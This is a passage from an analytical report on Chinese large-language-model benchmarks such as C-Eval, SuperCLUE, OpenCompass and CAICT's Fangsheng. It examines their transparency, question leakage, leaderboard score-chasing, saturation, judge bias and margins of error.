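GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it came first on the open-ended questions with 94.64%. The team compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on a sample of answers and found high agreement. The team also took steps against some known faults, including a preference for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first, but didn't list a judge's possible preference for its own style. GPT-4 probably deserved first place in 2023, since it also won the multiple-choice test by more than six points, but the size of its lead on the open-ended questions is less certain.

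The three parts also differ in how well they resist leaks. Visitors write their own questions, so developers can't memorise them in advance, but nobody can rerun the same votes later. The 600 open-ended questions can be rerun, but there are few enough that a company could prepare a good answer to each one.

SuperCLUE's team promised in 2023 to release the benchmark on CLUE's website. It is unclear whether that included every question, which models now act as judges, or how often CLUE replaces the questions. Changing the judge can change the ranking even if the models being tested stay the same, so CLUE should name the judge with every result. Lei Jing considers SuperCLUE relatively neutral but not very transparent, because the group controls the weights and scoring rules.

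### Fangsheng

Outsiders can check very little about Fangsheng from CAICT's main published account of it, a January 2026 report. The report names some of the tested models and charts their results, but its text includes no test or sample questions, prompts or raw answers. It is unclear whether CAICT has published any of these elsewhere, or whether outsiders can use the software that runs the tests.

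CAICT's model names are too vague for anyone to repeat its tests. It lists "Qwen3", for example, which is a family of models of very different sizes. On OpenCompass's academic leaderboard, one large Qwen3 model scored 71.84 and a small one scored 47.20. OpenCompass gives the full name of each version, and in several cases how much reasoning the model was set to do. Without those details, someone whose result differed from CAICT's couldn't tell whether CAICT had made a mistake or tested another version.

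CAICT also hasn't explained in its 2026 reports how it replaces questions, and its planned adaptive tool is for diagnosis, not for preventing leaks. If the alliance used the same questions in all six rounds of tests up to April 2025, it has sent them to many companies' servers, and they may no longer be secret.

CAICT lists cheating on leaderboards and immature methods for detecting contamination among the weaknesses of AI testing worldwide. It also mentions "shell" models, which a company builds on someone else's model and presents as its own. Testers still depend on watermarks hidden in the original model to detect these.

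Fangsheng probably has the same weakness, because CAICT doesn't describe a better method. These comments aren't specifically about Fangsheng, though, and they don't show that anyone has cheated on it. A company that does well on Fangsheng can't cite a published contamination check as evidence that its score is genuine.

As CAICT points out, changing test questions often is difficult because high-quality test data is expensive to label and review, and people still have to check the questions that automatic methods produce. At ten minutes per question, checking 5,000 replacements, about the size of the Fangsheng-Code 2.0 collection, would take one person more than 800 hours.

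CAICT could be more open without revealing its next test. After each round, it could retire some questions and publish them with the prompts, exact model versions and the models' raw answers, so that outsiders could check the quality of the questions and the marking. C-Eval's method of publishing all the questions and hiding the correct answers would suit Fangsheng less well, because companies could still prepare for questions that CAICT planned to reuse.

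### The five compared

"Unknown" in this table means that the practice is unclear, not that the operator has no such practice.

| | Questions | Answers | Code | Raw model outputs | Refresh cycle | Contamination checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C-Eval** | All public | Public for 1,606; other 12,342 withheld at launch, with no sign of release | Public | Unknown | No regular cycle known | Avoided national exams and withheld test answers; no regular check known |
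| **OpenCompass, academic leaderboard** | Public test sets | Mostly public | Public | Saved for anyone who runs the software; publication by the laboratory unknown | Depends on each test set | None described in the 2026 paper |
| **OpenCompass, CompassBench** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for the full test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **FlagEval** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
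| **SuperCLUE** | Examples in the 2023 paper; full set unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A few examples in the 2023 paper; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Fangsheng** | None in the January 2026 report; otherwise unknown | None in the January 2026 report; otherwise unknown | Unknown | None in the January 2026 report; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Better methods planned; current checks unknown |

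## How far can the rankings be trusted?

Critics of Chinese leaderboards complain mainly that companies train for the tests, that the tests have become too easy and have little to do with real work, and that operators don't show how they reach or select their results.

### Score-chasing

Score-chasing (刷榜, *shuabang*) means training a model to do well on a particular leaderboard, either by using leaked questions or by training it intensively on the topics a test covers. Chen Chu, who works on large models, told Lei Jing that developers treat high leaderboard scores as a goal of training.

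Training a model on problems similar to those in a test isn't always cheating, since a model that has practised thousands of physics problems may be better at physics. The ranking is misleading when the practice fits the test so closely that the model does no better on other physics questions.

A developer can also enter a flattering version of its model. The clearest case in Lei Jing's article is that of the American company Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena in April 2025. The paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* then revealed that Meta had privately tested at least 27 variants and published only the best result. The variant on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and it gave long answers full of emojis. It fell to fifth when LMArena corrected for style, and the version developers could download came 32nd.

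Testing many variants raises the best score even if none is better than the others. Suppose 27 equally good versions average 50%, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points. The best of them will typically score about 56%.

It is unclear whether any company has done this on C-Eval or SuperCLUE. C-Eval lets each user store ten results and delete old ones, so a developer could easily compare many versions. But its test set is so large that luck alone would add only about half a point to a score near 90%.

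### Two studies of memorised questions

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, tested six small models, all now long out of date, on 20,477 questions from Chinese exams. A model that understands a question should still answer it correctly after small changes. The team shuffled the answer options, had GPT-4 reword the questions, and finally removed the questions and showed only the options. These are the results for social sciences, where guessing would score about 25%:

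| Model | Original | Options shuffled | Question reworded | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM1-6B | 36.5% | 29.8% | 33.1% | 27.9% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 53.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 28.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 57.2% | 55.9% | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| InternLM-7B | 58.6% | 54.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59.9% | 54.1% | 33.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 61.2% | 56.9% | 42.4% | 30.5% |

The five stronger models scored 12 to 26 points lower on the reworded questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models remember more but still struggle when a question changes. ChatGLM1, which came out before the test, lost only about three points, which fits the idea that later models had been trained on the questions. But its original score was not far above guessing, so it had less room to fall. GPT-4 may also have made some questions less clear when rewording them, which would lower any model's score.

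Other results suggest that leaked test data doesn't explain most of the progress. When the team removed the questions, all six models' scores fell close to chance. A model that had memorised the right options should have done better. The team also trained ChatGLM1 on the test itself, and it still generally scored below ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3.

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, is a much larger study and covers newer models. The team collected exam questions from Chinese universities, had two graduate students check each one, and kept 78,009. They then used a language model to expand these into more than 220,000, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones. Each test run draws a new set of 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten disciplines. GPT-4o marks every answer from 0 to 3, and the team converts the total to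 a score out of 100.

The team tested nearly 60 models between June 2023 and December 2025. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro came first with 93.67, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (91.23), Gemini 2.5 Pro (91.07) and GPT-5 (87.90). The order stayed the same when the team drew new samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, so the choice of questions probably doesn't affect the ranking much.

The scoring method's adjustment for different question sets is less convincing. The team divides each model's score by the best model's to make the sets comparable, but the published table divides every model's score by 93.67. This leaves the order unchanged, so it can't correct for one model having drawn harder questions than another.

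The team also compared three judge models and found no bias towards particular model families. The differences were at most 0.12 on the three-point scale, or four points out of 100, which is more than the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

Zhang and colleagues argue that leaks distort C-Eval's rankings. They hid part of each question and asked models to fill it in, which is easier for a model that saw the text in training. Each model had three attempts at 1,000 questions:

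| Model | LLMEval-Fair rank | C-Eval rank | LLMEval-Fair blanks completed | C-Eval blanks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | Not listed | Not listed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 4 | 80 | 136 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 3 | 1 | 76 | 117 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 5 | 36 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 179 | 224 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 6 | 48 | 62 |

Five of the six models with both figures completed more of C-Eval than of the new questions. The exception was o3-mini, with 45 on C-Eval and 75 on the new questions. The overall pattern is fairly good evidence that some C-Eval questions have leaked, although their wording may also be easier to guess.

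The evidence that leaks changed the ranking is weaker. C-Eval ranks Doubao and Claude two places higher than LLMEval-Fair does, and the paper links this to the two models completing the most blanks. But DeepSeek-V3 completed more blanks than Doubao, and C-Eval ranks it two places lower than LLMEval-Fair does. The top three models are also within 1.5 points of each other on LLMEval-Fair, so a small change in scores could reorder them.

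The reported correlation between the two rankings is 0.657, though the ranks in the table give 0.60. With only six models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as strong as the reported one about 16% of the time. The study therefore can't establish how closely the two tests agree.

LLMEval-Fair may also become easier to game because the team has released its full question bank. This helps other researchers check the work, but developers can now train on the questions.

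### Saturation

When C-Eval launched in 2023, GPT-4 led with 66.4%. The score-tracking site LLM Stats, on its page *C-Eval*, now lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 93.3%, its Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 93.0% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Base at 92.5%. It is unclear whether the developers used the same prompts or which part of C-Eval each score comes from.

The two Qwen models are 0.3 points apart. On the 1,346 validation questions, that would be four questions, and each score would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. On the full test part, it would be about 37 questions, still too few to separate the models reliably. The 7% of questions marked wrong also includes any whose stored answers are wrong.

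A score above 90% isn't proof of cheating, because the best models also score about 90 on LLMEval-Fair, whose questions were supposed to be new to them. Zhang and colleagues see this ceiling as a limit of current model designs, but faulty questions or strict marking could also cause it.

A saturated test can't identify the best model, but it can still be useful for smaller models and for detecting serious faults. A large model that scored only 70% on C-Eval today, for example, would clearly have a problem.

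### Distance from real work

Peng Xin, who complained that most coding tests are contests of skill, knows the field. Fudan University lists him as a professor and vice director of the China Computer Federation's technical committee on software engineering. But he was speaking at the launch of Fangsheng-Code 2.0, in which Fudan is a partner, so he was also promoting an alternative. ITBear reports no figures to support his claim.

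The criticism is still plausible. A typical contest problem states exactly what the program should do, but a programmer working on a company's code often has to find out what is wrong, decide where to fix it, and avoid breaking something else. Qin Sisi of CAICT added at the same event that tests of agents should cover how well they cooperate and how they handle errors.

Rankings based on correct answers also leave out speed and cost. *大语言模型推理能力榜* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Hong Kong, reports both alongside reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 took an average of 128 seconds to answer, while GPT-4o took about five. DeepSeek-R1 cost 49 yuan per thousand questions, while the cheapest model, Yi-Lightning, cost 0.58 yuan. A customer-service company might reasonably choose a slightly less accurate model that answers in five seconds.

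Exam-style tests are cheap to run and repeatable, while tests from real projects favour the programming languages and habits of the companies that supplied the code. A buyer could use an exam-style ranking to make a shortlist, then try those models on its own work.

### Hidden weights and selective results

A second HKU test shows why SuperCLUE's partly hidden weights matter. In *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告* (2025), Jiang's team marked answers to olympiad mathematics problems for correctness, logic and originality. DeepSeek-V3 scored 26, 14 and 22, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 17, 25 and 22. The team's weighted total put V3 ahead, 22 to 20, but a plain average would put R1 ahead, 21.3 to 20.7. Neither order is wrong, and readers can work out the second only because the team published the separate scores.

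Companies can also choose which results to advertise. In June 2026, StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash ranked first for output speed, not answer quality, on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That result is useful to some buyers, provided it is advertised as a speed ranking.

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark gives some evidence of how CAICT selects results. It is separate from Fangsheng and tests models' safety rather than their general ability. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates."

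Ding also thought its scope had shrunk. The first version, in April 2024, covered topics such as whether a model seeks power. Ding recalled in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the update of 8 May 2025 reported only on hallucination (presenting false information as fact).

He later corrected this view in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. In July 2025, CAICT published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". One narrow update therefore didn't mean the whole programme had narrowed.

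Ding's other criticism, that most of the results don't name the model, still stands. CAICT reported, for example, that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack, but it didn't say which model, so buyers don't know which one to avoid.

Leaving names out of the published results may persuade more companies to take part, since registration is voluntary. But companies that expect bad results can choose not to register, so the published results may make the industry look safer than it is. None of this shows how CAICT selects Fangsheng's results.

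### Why did Doubao come first in one test and 17th in another?

CAICT found that Chinese models match foreign ones in basic ability but trail in reasoning. HKU's first reasoning test, in August 2025, seems to contradict this, since Doubao came first and GPT-5 second. But American models took the top six places in the olympiad test soon afterwards.

| | August reasoning test | Olympiad test |
|---|---|---|
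| Models | 36 | 37 |
| Questions | Logic, common sense, school subjects, decisions and ethics | National and international olympiad problems |
| Markers | 38 graduate students | Three people from olympiad training teams |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (thinking) | 93 (1st) | 20 (joint 17th) |
| GPT-5 (automatic) | 91.5 (2nd) | 22 (joint 14th) |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | No score reported | 48 (1st) |

Question difficulty probably explains much of the change. About 60% of the August questions were easy, and the top four models finished within 2.5 points of each other. On the olympiad problems, GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 28 points higher than Doubao. The best Chinese models on these problems, Qwen3 in thinking mode and Step R1-V-Mini, scored 28.

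Which version of GPT-5 is tested matters almost as much. Its automatic mode selects whether to reason at length on each question. Jiang and colleagues found that in August this mode sometimes used the ordinary model for harder questions and got them wrong. On the olympiad problems, it scored 26 points lower than the thinking mode. GPT-5 might well have come first in the August test if it had reasoned at length on every question.

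Language can't explain the reversal, because HKU ran both tests in Chinese. Testing in Chinese may still have helped Doubao in August. One sample question asks for the term for a distant relative, and Chinese has many more such terms than English. In HKU's *港大經管學院發佈中文語境下AI「最強大腦」評測* (2025), Jiang said that a model's reasoning is closely tied to its language and culture. Doubao also came first on LLMEval-Fair, which uses Chinese questions. It is unclear which languages CAICT used.

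HKU tested models from the summer of 2025, while CAICT's leading group in December included newer ones such as GPT-5.2. None of these results reliably shows which country leads in late 2026.

CAICT and HKU agree more than the August ranking suggests. Both found that Chinese models did about as well as American ones on easier questions, and that the best American models were clearly ahead on hard ones. HKU's result makes CAICT's finding more believable because HKU used its own questions and markers. It doesn't confirm the size of the gap on Fangsheng, since CAICT's text gives no figure for it.

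The order changes again when tests measure other abilities. GPT-4.1 came second with 90 in HKU's test of reasoning about images but scored only 11 on the olympiad problems. Two versions of GPT-5 led the team's hallucination test, which Jiang, Lu and colleagues describe in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*.

### How much of a gap is noise?

Even a fair test contains some luck, because a different set of questions would have given slightly different scores. For independent pass-or-fail cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

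1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of cases. The formula gives the margin of about six points for Fangsheng-Code 2.0's 287 selected cases. CAICT has not published this figure, which is included only to illustrate the effect of sample size.

| Number of cases | Where this number comes from | Margin at a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Minimum per ability in the national standard | 6.9 points |
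| 287 | Selected cases in Fangsheng-Code 2.0 | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | One LLMEval-Fair run | 3.1 points |
| 12,342 | C-Eval's test part | 0.9 points |

When two models take the same 287 cases, the gap between their scores depends only on the cases that one passes and the other fails. Suppose there are 57 such cases, and Model A passes 33 of them while Model B passes the other 24. Model A then leads by nine cases, or about three percentage points. If the models were equally good, one of them would still get a lead at least this large by chance more than a quarter of the time.

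The real uncertainty could be greater than the formula's estimate. If 20 cases come from the same software project, a model that misunderstands the project may fail all of them, so they don't count as 20 independent cases. The formula also doesn't account for leaked questions, wrong answer keys or biased judges.

Operators could make this clearer by publishing a margin of error with each score, or by grouping models whose scores are too close to separate. Jiang's team ranked its August models and also sorted them into five tiers. The number of questions in that test is unclear, so readers can't tell whether Doubao's 1.5-point lead over GPT-5 was more than luck.
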